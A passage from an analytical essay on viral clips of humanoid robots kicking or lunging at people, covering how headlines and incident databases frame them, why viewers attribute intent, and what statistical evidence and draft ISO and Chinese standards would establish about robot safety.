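| Saratov | "Started a fight", in Russian (Jin) | The robot was the aggressor, although the man pushed first |
| Urumqi | "Goes rogue" (Reddit post) | The robot departed from its instructions |
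| Urumqi | "Accidentally hit", in Russian (Life.ru) | Nobody meant the kick to land, which is likely but unproven |
| Urumqi | "The moment a child approached, a kick" (Lim) | The boy's approach may have set off the kick |

None of the Saratov headlines mentions the employee's apparent touch, which came between the push and the kicks. Without it, the kicks seem to be a direct response to the push. The articles are more careful than their headlines. Ameesha S's summary describes the robot as "appearing to kick" the man, and Jin's subheading mentions the theory that someone staged the video.

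A commentator who openly admits doubt may still leave out the right explanation. SoloDuque (2026), in *¿Se «emberracaron» las máquinas?*, puts "attacks" in quotation marks and asks whether the Saratov robot got angry or was automatically recovering its balance. These two options leave out a stored routine, a remote operator and a stunt. Recovering balance might explain a hop or a quick step, but it is a poor explanation for a fighting stance followed by several kicks.

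### The OECD monitor's summaries

The AI-generated entries in the OECD's incident monitor sometimes describe an attack and give a technical cause for it in the same paragraph. The summary in OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*, which covers the February 2025 lunge, says the robot "malfunctioned and attacked" someone who had held out a hand, because of "a programming or sensor error". An attack implies a target, but the robot had none if a bad sensor reading made it lurch, and a sensor error alone would not explain why it had selected a person.

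Even if "attack" is meant loosely, as any sudden, harmful movement, the rest of the entry suggests that the robot was pursuing an aim. It describes the robot as behaving "aggressively" and classes its task partly as "goal-driven organisation". It also lists physical injury as a type of harm, although it notes that nobody reported one. The entry gives the maker's explanation without its qualification; Unitree had reportedly called a software setting or faulty sensor the "most likely" cause.

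The summaries accompany collections of news articles, so the word "attacked" probably came from the press. An equally short summary could keep to the evidence: "A humanoid robot moved abruptly towards spectators, and staff pulled it back. Nobody reported an injury. The maker suspects a software setting or a sensor."

According to the OECD monitor's entry on the Saratov shop, the robot may have been under remote control, but this uncertainty doesn't matter because "the AI system's behavior caused the incident" either way. The kick was equally dangerous in both cases, but the AI system may not have caused it, since an employee may have started it. The entry also doesn't mention that the shop may have staged the scene.

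### Why people see intentions in a robot

Headlines are only part of why viewers attribute motives to robots. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict what something will do: using the laws of physics, using knowledge of how it was designed, or assuming that it has beliefs and goals. Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance. It is often the only practical one for spectators, because they know neither the robot's program nor the state of its motors.

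People can take the intentional stance toward a robot without believing that it has a mind. Thellman and colleagues point out that people understand Donald Duck's anger without thinking that he exists. A viewer who writes that a robot "got angry" may therefore be using shorthand, or joking.

Making a robot's face more humanoid seems to have little effect on whether people see a mind in it. In *Seeing Minds in Others*, Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016) showed 160 people a series of faces that changed in steps of 10% from a mechanical robot to a humanoid robot, then to a human. Participants rated whether each one looked alive, had a mind or would feel pain. The ratings stayed flat from the mechanical robot to the humanoid and rose only once human features appeared. The study used still pictures of faces, so it does not show what effect a walking body with arms and legs has.

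Thellman and colleagues gave 90 students pictures and descriptions of eight acts in a kitchen, such as breaking a glass. One group saw a person and the other saw a humanoid robot, and the two groups judged the acts about equally intentional. The study did not include a robot of another shape, so it does not show that the human shape caused the similarity. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* likewise suggests human-like appearance only as a possible reason why people sometimes attributed intentions to the humanoid in its own study.

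*Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots* (Zerka, 2023) did compare shapes. Participants saw a picture of a human, a human-like robot or a more mechanical one, then judged whether acts such as breaking a window were deliberate or accidental. In the final sample of 206 people, those who saw either robot judged typical accidents to be deliberate more often than those who saw the human. Judgments of the two robots did not differ significantly. People who had only 2.4 seconds to answer, and so were closer to someone scrolling past a clip, judged 36% of these accidents to be deliberate, compared with 25% among those without a time limit.

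Zerka suggests that people expect machines not to make mistakes and so assume that whatever a robot does was programmed. If so, "on purpose" may mean that the robot's designer, not the robot, intended the act. The effect depends on the act. In a pilot study, 55% of participants thought a man who "kicked the dog" had done it deliberately, but only 19% thought so of a robot. The dog sentence is the closest to the viral clips, and its result was the opposite of the main one. The questionnaire was not very reliable, and participants read sentences instead of watching a robot move.

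Movement that looks like a reaction can suggest a purpose even when the machine has no human features. *Intentional Artifacts* (Terada, Shamoto and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment with a motorised chair that carried out a random series of movements prepared in advance. The movements were the same in both conditions, but in one the chair moved half a second after the participant did, and in the other it moved every five seconds.

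With the reactive timing, 75% of participants thought the chair's behaviour had a purpose, compared with 44% when it moved on a timer. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.073), but participants were significantly more likely to take the intentional stance towards the reactive chair. Some said it was running away to avoid being sat on. *Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction using Multiple Cameras* (Yamaguchi, Terada and Ito, 2008) also found that a chair's reactive movements affected whether people attributed mental states to it.

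In the Saratov clip, too, the kicks would look like a response to the push whether the push caused them or an employee happened to start a stored routine at that moment. The chair's movements did depend on what people did, but it was not fleeing from anyone, so even proof that the push triggered the kicks would not show that the robot was retaliating.

What a robot does after contact also affects the impression it makes. *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* used five-second videos of a robot that ran into a cardboard cube. Participants rated the robot's sensitivity to its surroundings at 58.5 on average when it stopped on contact and 40.0 when it pushed the cube along. This may help explain why viewers saw shame when the Urumqi robot stepped back from the boy. Prada also wrote about the robot's embarrassment, but then corrected the description, saying that the robot felt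 nothing and any embarrassment belonged to its human handlers.

Studies disagree about whether watching a video makes such impressions stronger than being present. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, ran three experiments with NAO, a small humanoid:

| Setting | Participants | What the researchers varied | Effect on how much mind people attributed to the robot |
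|---|---|---|---|
| Online, with a picture | 77 | A description that suggested more or less of a mind | 0.76 standard deviations |
| Online, with videos | 62 | Social or plain behaviour, such as gestures and varied phrases | 0.82 standard deviations |
| In person, playing a puzzle game | 99 | Both | No significant effect of either |

The online results suggest that a caption could change what viewers think they are watching. Direct comparisons between the online and in-person settings were not statistically significant, so they do not show that people in the room are harder to influence. The in-person meeting also lasted about five times as long and involved playing with the robot, so physical presence was not the only difference.

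In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), changes in how a robot arm moved affected people in the room more than people who watched a video. But video viewers still attributed a particular intention to the arm when it withdrew faster. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) cites earlier research that found strong agreement between people's reactions to a robot approaching live and on film. None of these experiments showed a robot hitting someone, so it is still unknown how much video distorts the impression of a kick.

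### Evidence that would separate the readings

The explanations make different predictions, and an investigator with access to the robot could test most of them.

| Reading | What it predicts | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| The robot turned on someone | The movement depends on who is there and follows them if they move | Logs in which the program registers a person and then selects a harmful action towards them |
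| The machine malfunctioned | The robot departs from its commands, or a bad reading produces a bad command, whoever is nearby | Sensor readings, commands and joint movements from the seconds before |
| Someone was careless | The robot does what it was told, or a foreseeable fault occurs, with people too close | The operator's commands, the floor plan and the venue's safety rules |
| Someone staged the scene | The people involved know what is coming | Uncut footage, earlier takes and messages between staff |

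A useful first test would be to touch the Saratov robot on the back again in an otherwise empty room. If it performed the same kicks, the idea that it had singled out the man would lose most of its support. If it did nothing, the result would be less clear, because the original fault might not recur or the program might respond only to a person.

Several interpretations of the same event can be true at once. In Xi'an, a control fault could have started the embrace, and poor safeguards could have allowed the robot to reach the student. The Saratov shop could have planned a comic kick and then lost control of the robot when its foot landed on the counter. A robot can also have both "turned on someone" and "malfunctioned" if its program wrongly selected a person as a target. But a robot that accurately performs a kick its operator started has not "gone rogue."

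The remedy depends on which explanation is true. A faulty sensor needs repairs and more testing, a careless operator needs training, and a stunt needs to be labelled as one. Barriers help in nearly every case, which is why people who disagree about the cause often recommend them. Strathearn and Sobolewska also propose cushioning, and lights or sounds that signal what a robot is about to do.

### The charge of alarmism

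Strathearn and Sobolewska warn that wrongly blaming AI could spread mistrust and confusion. Their concern is reasonable, because "attack" stories can make people fear a hostile motive, and these clips provide no evidence of one. But people who are wrong about the motive can still be right to worry about distance and supervision. A parent who believes that the Urumqi robot went rogue is still sensible to keep a child well away from the next show.

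Commentators who reject the idea that the robots act out of malice still accept that they can endanger people. Strathearn and Sobolewska wrote in 2025 that robots able to attack intentionally were a long way off, but called the risk to the public "clearly real enough". Knutsson asked for careful supervision while dismissing talk of a robot rebellion. Ticong wrote that none of the incidents proves humanoids "dangerous by default", but also that the margin for error shrinks when people stand within reach.

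A mistaken explanation may lead people to take the wrong precautions. Someone who thinks the Saratov robot was defending itself might conclude that a robot is safe as long as nobody provokes it, but the boy in Urumqi had only leaned in. Talk of an attack can also draw attention away from whoever decided how close the audience would stand. Strathearn and Sobolewska note that any discussion of liability would first have to establish whether human error or a mechanical malfunction caused the harm, and calling the incident an attack does not establish that.

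## What one demonstration can and cannot prove about safety

People use the same clip to support claims that need different evidence. The video of the Urumqi kick shows that a robot's foot can hit a child at a public show, but not why this happened, how often it happens, whether a human performer would have been safer or whether other venues should expect similar incidents.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

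| Claim | Evidence needed | For the Urumqi kick |
|---|---|---|
| It can happen | One genuine recording | The video |
| This is why | Logs, or repeated trials in which only the suspected cause changes | The robot's mode, its commands and any sensor data it used |
| This is how often | Every incident, and the exposure | Kicks that landed, and shows with children that close |
| It is worse than the alternative | The same rate for whatever would do the job instead | How often human martial artists hit spectators at that distance |
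| It would happen in normal use | Conditions like those in which people usually run the robot | Whether venues usually let children stand within reach |

These claims can be established in any order. An insurer may know how often a robot injures people without knowing the cause, and an engineer who has found out why one robot thrashed may still not know how often others do. Cix Liv's explanation of what caused the H1's behaviour on the crane, even if it is right, doesn't show how often teams start a controller with the robot in the air.

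A few trials are often enough to test a cause. Liv's team could start the same controller ten times with the robot hanging and ten times with its feet on the floor, in random order. Suppose the robot thrashed in all ten hanging runs and in none of the others. If its position made no difference, the chance that the ten thrashing runs would be exactly the ten hanging runs would be 1 in 184,756. These twenty runs would nearly settle whether hanging the robot causes the thrashing, but they would be far too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs.

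A single clip is also strong evidence against a claim that something never happens. If a maker promises that its robot always stops for people, one genuine recording of the robot walking into someone disproves the promise, though no single recording of the robot stopping could prove it.

### Staging is not the flaw

A staged demonstration can be informative, though viewers often dismiss clips because they are staged. Engineers stage car crash tests by choosing the car, the barrier and the speed, putting dummies in the seats and filming the wreck. These tests are informative because the testing body publishes the conditions, uses the same ones for every model and reports the cars that do badly. But a crash test only measures how well a car protects people in one kind of crash, and only road statistics can show how often such crashes happen.

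The Siemens engineers also staged a failure, by switching off their own robot's wireless connection. Their result is useful because they described the conditions and reported all twelve trials. The BB gun video lacks a harmless request for comparison and a count of takes, and it would lack them even if it were unscripted.

As with the chatbot's replies, even a rare failure becomes likely over enough takes. If a robot has a 2% chance of failing in each take, the chance of at least one failure in 50 takes is

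1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Someone who wants to alarm people could publish the one take out of 50 in which the robot fell, and the maker could publish one of the others. Either film would mislead viewers about how often the robot fails. If either of them published all 50 takes, viewers could estimate the failure rate, but only roughly, because one failure in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to about 11%.

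Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration reveals nothing about the rare, messy situations that determine whether a robot is safe around people. This is true of a film of a robot succeeding, but a film of a failure does reveal something about those situations, though not how rare they are.

### How long a clean record has to be

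A robot that has never hurt anyone may be safe, or it may not have run for long enough. Statisticians have a simple rule for this. If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The rule also works for hours of running time if the chance of an accident is the same in every hour.

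| Clean record | Highest rate it leaves plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 trials | 1 failure in 100 trials |
| 1,250 hours | 1 injury in about 420 hours |
| 30,000 hours | 1 injury in 10,000 hours |
| 3 million hours | 1 injury in a million hours |

These figures are upper limits, so a robot that completes 300 trials without a failure may fail far less than once in 100, but 300 trials are too few to show it. If one injury occurs during testing, a team would need about 47,000 hours instead of 30,000 to support the limit of one in 10,000.

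The last row matters because engineers demand failure rates of that order from safety equipment. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains performance level d, the second-highest of five grades for safety functions. This level allows one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. One robot would have to run day and night for more than 340 years without a dangerous failure to support even the weaker figure. Engineers therefore calculate such rates from the known failure rates of the parts, but they cannot yet do this for the balancing program that brings a humanoid to a stop.

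The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but robot trials often aren't. If a robot slips only on wet tiles, 300 runs on dry carpet are no more likely to expose the problem than one run. Varying the floor, the lighting, the robot and the people from trial to trial usually reveals more than repeating one set-up.

### Figure's 1,250 hours at BMW

In one of the best-documented humanoid deployments, Figure's robots worked at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for 11 months. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture. This is much better evidence than a film because the company reports how long the robots ran.

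However, the page has no count of injuries, near misses or falls. Figure defines an intervention as a person having to pause or reset the robot, and its goal was none per shift. It also aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles. The page lists both targets but not the results. Figure logged every intervention, according to the page, so it presumably knows how many there were.

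Even if nobody was hurt, an injury rate of up to one in about 420 hours would still be plausible from this record. At the plant's schedule of ten hours a day, five days a week, that is one injury every eight weeks for each robot. To support a limit of one injury in 10,000 hours, Figure would need 24 times as many hours without an injury, which would take 12 robots working full shifts for a year.

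The same record can sound safer in other units. With three parts to a cycle, 90,000 parts make about 30,000 cycles, so a clean record would put the upper limit on the injury rate at one in 10,000 cycles. This is the same rate as one in 420 hours, because the robots averaged about two and a half minutes of running time per cycle. Buyers comparing two robots should first convert their records to the same unit.

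Hours near people would be a better measure than total hours, since a robot working alone cannot hit anyone. Figure does not state how close the plant's workers came to the robots. If, for illustration, someone was within reach 5% of the time, the relevant exposure would be about 63 hours. Even with no injuries in that time, a rate as high as one injury per 21 hours within reach of someone would still be plausible.

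Two other facts limit how far the record applies elsewhere. Only two robots did the work, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025), and both did the same task in the same building. Figure has also retired that model and redesigned the wrist electronics in its successor, because the forearm failed most often at BMW. The change probably makes the new robot more reliable, but it also means that the old robots' hours are only partial evidence of the new one's safety.

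None of this suggests that the robots were dangerous. The deployment shows that a humanoid can do one factory job for months, and Figure mainly cites it as evidence of that. The deployment was too short to show that injuries are rare.

### A study of 126 recorded events

Researchers who cannot run robots for 30,000 hours can collect incidents that others have recorded. In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) gathered 126 events involving humanoids and people: 48 from peer-reviewed papers, 15 from published industrial demonstration reports and 63 from online videos. Wen and a second person labelled each event with the type of accident and the warning signs that preceded it. Their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

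Wen sorted the events into 12 types. The most common was a robot falling onto a person, with 18 events (14.3%), followed by blows from an arm or torso with 15 (11.9%) and movements caused by perception errors with 13 (10.3%). Another 12 events involved crushing or pinching during a handover.

These percentages are shares of the collection, not chances of an accident. If the 18 falls came from a million hours near people, a robot would fall onto someone about once in 56,000 hours, and if they came from 10,000 hours, about once in 560. The share would be 14.3% in both cases. Wen does not give the hours, and they would be hard to reconstruct from papers and videos.

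Even the ranking of the types is uncertain. If the 126 events were a random sample of all such accidents, the true share of falls could be between about 9% and 22%, and that of perception errors between about 6% and 17%. These ranges overlap enough that perception errors could be more common than falls. The events are also not a random sample, because a fall is easy to see in a video, while a perception error usually has to be inferred.

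Wen excluded edited, staged and purely promotional videos, which removes the most obvious fakes. But Wen treated manufacturers' channels and conference demonstrations as reliable sources, and a robot at a conference is performing for an audience. Videos also needed a stable camera and a clear view of the robot and the people near it. This makes the labels more trustworthy but would tend to exclude the shaky phone clips in which many accidents at street shows appear.

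The collection covers industrial tasks such as assembly, inspection and carrying loads together with a person. The five robots it names are Atlas, Digit, Apollo, HRP-5P and TALOS. None of them comes from AgiBot or Unitree, which dominate shipments. A factory planner could reasonably use the 12 types as a checklist of what might go wrong, but they would be less useful to a shopping centre that wants to hire a dancing G1.

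Wen also found that about 73% of the accidents had at least two warning signs within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, such as a foot slipping and the torso suddenly twisting. This does not show that a robot with two such signs will probably have an accident, because the collection contains only events that ended badly. A robot might slip and twist 1,000 times a month and recover in 996 of those cases. The four accidents would fit Wen's finding, even though the two signs would lead to an accident only 0.4% of the time.

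The study does include a formula for the probability of an accident, which rises from 0.12 with one warning sign to 0.81 with three:

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

Here m is the number of different warning signs, q is how often they have occurred in a short period, and a, b and c are constants, which Wen set at 1.6, 2 and 1.2 to demonstrate the method. Wen describes the formula as a heuristic that still needs testing on real robots. The 0.81 is therefore a score that a controller might use to decide when to slow down. It does not mean that 81 out of 100 robots in that state would fall on someone.

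### What incident databases count

Two public collections, the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, include humanoid incidents of every kind. The OECD's monitor draws its cases from news articles, while the AI Incident Database relies on reports that people submit. The database stores the text of each report separately from the incident it belongs to, so readers can check what a journalist wrote. Both collections depend mostly on someone having filmed or reported an event, and neither records how much time humanoids spend around people.

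Incident collections can also count events a reader would not expect. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* covers the H1 that thrashed on the crane and hurt nobody. The entry classes it as an incident rather than a hazard, on the grounds that the danger to the technicians was real. Including near misses is sensible because they show what could injure someone next time. But this one is in the collection because Liv posted the clip and asked people to share it. The same accident would be missing if it had happened at a laboratory that kept quiet.

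It is easy to overcount robot attacks when searching the stored reports. The AI Incident Database's copy of the Daily Mail article on the February 2025 festival lunge also describes a Tesla engineer injured "in December" and a South Korean worker killed "in November". The Tesla accident appears in an injury report from 2021, and the South Korean one happened in 2023. Both involved industrial machines for moving goods or parts, not humanoids. A careless reader would count three recent attacks, one of them fatal, instead of one lunge that apparently hurt nobody.

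| Collection | How events get in | What a count of its events measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wen | A researcher selects papers, demonstration reports and clear videos | How often each type appears in those sources |
| OECD monitor | News coverage, which AI summarises and classifies | How many events the press noticed, including some near misses |
| AI Incident Database | People submit reports for editors to process | How many events someone noticed and submitted |

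Collections of incident reports are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. A venue that reads ten reports of robots hitting children at the edge of a stage has good reason to move the barrier back, however often this happens. The collections are misleading when someone divides one count by another or assumes a rising count means the danger is rising.

### Why shipments do not measure exposure

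A rising count of incidents may only mean that there are more robots. Market researchers' shipment figures are the closest public measure of exposure, but their totals disagree. CGTN (2026) and IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) report figures from the research firm IDC. TechNode (2026) reports Omdia's, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three other counts.

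| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | About 13,000 | — |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 installations | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | About 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | — | 19,100 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry group | — | More than 30,000, from Chinese makers alone |

The firms may define a humanoid differently, for example by counting or excluding robots on wheels. The industry group's figure is the highest even though it excludes foreign makers, and such a group has a reason to make the market look large.

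Despite the disagreement, shipments have grown enough to change how the clips should be interpreted. IDC's shipment figure for the first half of 2026 was more than five times that of a year earlier. If the number of accident clips also grew fivefold, the number per robot shipped would have stayed about the same.

Shipments also help explain why the Unitree G1 appears in so many clips. According to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026), Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 31% of the world total, and most were G1s. A model that common would be involved in many accidents even if it were no more dangerous than its competitors. To compare its safety with another robot's, an analyst would need to know how many hours each spent doing similar things near people.

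Robots that have left the factory may also run for very different amounts of time. Suppose 25,000 robots injured 20 people in half a year. The rate would be one injury per 125,000 hours of operation if each robot ran for 100 hours, but one per 1.25 million if each ran for 1,000. The number of robots in use is also uncertain, since only a few thousand of the humanoids installed in 2025 were reportedly working.

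The robots' uses are also changing. IDC found that research and education, performances, and government centres that collect training data together accounted for 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025. More robots went to factories, shops and tourist sites, and small, cheap models began to reach private buyers. A rate measured in university laboratories would be a poor guide to how robots behave in a home with children.

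No public source appears to record the figures that matter most:

- hours of operation with people within reach, split by control mode
- the number of people nearby, and how many of them were children
- the robot's model and software version
- falls, emergency stops and near misses as well as injuries

Makers could supply much of this, since their robots already record joint movements and commands. Venues would have to supply the rest, because a robot playing back a dance may not register who is watching. China accounts for most humanoid robot shipments, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), so a collection built mainly on English-language news would miss many local reports.

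### A demonstration that would inform

To show that its dancing robot was safe at a shopping centre, a maker could run a test much like a crash test. Before the first run, it would publish the robot's model, software and control mode, the routine, the floor and the distance to the audience. It would also announce the number of runs and define what counts as a failure, such as any contact with a spectator or any step outside a marked area. Otherwise the maker could change the definition after seeing the results, or stop filming as soon as they looked good.

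Dummies the size of adults and children, fitted with force and pressure sensors, would stand in for the audience. Someone from outside the company would place them, so the team couldn't choose spots the robot never reaches. An unbroken recording of every run and the robot's complete logs would let others check the results and the explanation.

The test would also need a control condition, in which the team switches off the protection it wants to evaluate. Suppose the robot never touches a dummy in 100 runs with its person detector on. If it also never touches one in 100 runs with the detector off, the clean record is evidence that the dummy was far enough away, not that the detector works. If it instead hits a dummy in 30 of the runs with the detector off, the detector probably works.

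The most useful step would be to introduce faults on purpose. The team could cut the radio link, delay a stop command, make part of the floor slippery, push the robot or feed it a false sensor reading. This reduces the problem of sample size, because the team no longer has to wait for a rare fault. The injury rate from one kind of fault is

injuries per hour = faults per hour × chance that a fault leads to an injury

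Suppose the radio link fails once in 1,000 hours. Waiting for 300 failures would take 300,000 hours, but causing them deliberately, at five minutes each, would take 25. If the robot never touched a dummy in those trials, the upper limit on the chance that a lost link leads to contact would be about 1%, and the limit on injuries from lost links would be about one in 100,000 hours. A maker that already knew how often the link fails could establish that limit in a week. Without fault injection, it would need 300,000 hours of operation with no such injuries.

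The calculation covers only the faults that someone thought of, and few people would have listed "six numbers in the wrong order" as a possible fault before that error made a simulated robot collapse. It also depends on the artificial faults resembling natural ones. Unplugging a cable while the robot stands still is a much easier test than losing a connection halfway through a spin.

Dummies are limited too, because they don't react. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the South Korean policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that a robot changes what people do, which changes what the robot perceives and does next. For example, the spectator in Chengdu reportedly ran into the approaching robot while trying to avoid it. Moving dummies could imitate some of these reactions. Trials with adult volunteers could cover others, but only with a slow, padded robot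 and after the dummy tests had gone well.

According to Koetsier, Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies data for training AI, thinks trust should depend on whether a company can show that its robots learn continuously from failures and unexpected situations. Cass puts humanoids about a decade behind self-driving cars in the data systems this requires. The advice suits iMerit's business, but it is sound, because a company can use records of its failures to answer questions that it could not answer with only a film. Evidence of learning would still not replace a failure rate, since a robot can improve every month and remain dangerous.

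### What the draft standards cover

Two draft international standards deal directly with humanoid safety, and neither would have required such a test at the street shows. The first, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that would fall over without active control. According to the ISO proposal behind it, existing standards left these machines out. The driverless truck standard excludes them, the industrial robot standard does not address the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard does not apply in industry.

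ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft in June 2026, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline that began in July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. The leaders of the American work on the standard include one person each from Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and a trade association, according to Tech Briefs. They know the machines better than most outsiders, but their employers will have to meet whatever the standard requires.

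The draft applies only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it would not cover the robots in Urumqi, Saratov or Xi'an. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. Read literally, this would exclude an H1 that someone steers with a joystick, even in a factory and even if a neural network keeps it upright. Such a robot can still fall on a worker, as an autonomous one can.

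The second draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, revises ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, and covers service robots in homes and businesses. It is much further along than the first, and in June 2026 it was a final draft awaiting formal approval. A draft of a separate standard for household robots, BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026), went out for public comment in January 2026.

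Lee accepts that the revision of ISO 13482 covers identifying hazards and assessing risks, but objects that it contains no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise when people and robots interact. A home robot has to cope with children, visitors, pets and clutter, which Lee calls the baseline rather than edge cases. Lee also argues that older people, often the intended users, have too little say in the working groups, so the standard may treat other people's movements as the norm.

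The table of contents of ISO's 2024 draft suggests that this criticism applies to only part of the standard. The draft has sections on collisions, contact with people, stability, stopping and the robot's autonomous decisions. Most of the hazards have their own clause on verification and validation (checking that the protection works), and an annex sets performance requirements for safety functions. But the headings don't show how strict each clause is, and a clause can require verification while letting the maker choose the number of trials. That would be a serious gap, because a dozen trials without a failure prove little.

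The complaint about enforcement is weaker, because enforcement comes from laws, which sometimes refer to standards, rather than from standards bodies. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that meet the standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The draft includes annexes that link it to European machinery law for this purpose.

The scope of ISO's draft standard has gaps that matter more for the clips. The draft excludes toy robots, robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour and any robot built before the standard's publication. The last exclusion is normal, but it would leave out the tens of thousands of humanoids that makers have already shipped. Small humanoids sold for children's education might count as toys and fall under toy rules instead. Sprinting robots can exceed the speed limit. A humanoid won the 100 metres at the 2026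 games in Beijing in 8.64 seconds, an average of about 42 kilometres an hour.

Other new standards measure how well a humanoid works. China Central Television's *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026) reports the publication of the first international standard for testing how legged robots move, including on stairs, on slopes and around obstacles. Common tests make results comparable, but good results don't show that a robot is safe around people, because one that climbs stairs well can still kick a spectator.

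China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, about half a strolling pace. They also describe a shared simulation in which different makers' robots face the same scenes under the same rules. The recommended speed is a sensible precaution against a robot walking into someone, but it would not have prevented the kicks in Urumqi or Xiangyang, because a leg can swing much faster than the robot walks.

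Under the same standards, a robot should pick up rigid objects with one arm in at least 90% of attempts. How much a pass means depends on the number of attempts. A robot with a true success rate of 80% has a 38% chance of succeeding in at least nine of ten attempts. Its chance of succeeding in at least 90 of 100 is below 1%. A buyer should ask for the number of trials along with the certificate.

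In September 2025, a study group of the engineers' association IEEE (2025) called stability the area where humanoids most urgently need performance measures and safety validation. China's industry ministry has since proposed at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including ones for testing and safety. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the draft plan also calls for a unique identifier for each robot. If every robot had one and accident reports included it, investigators could tell whether two clips show the same machine and how many robots of that model are in use. They would still need the makers' logs to learn how long those robots had run near people.
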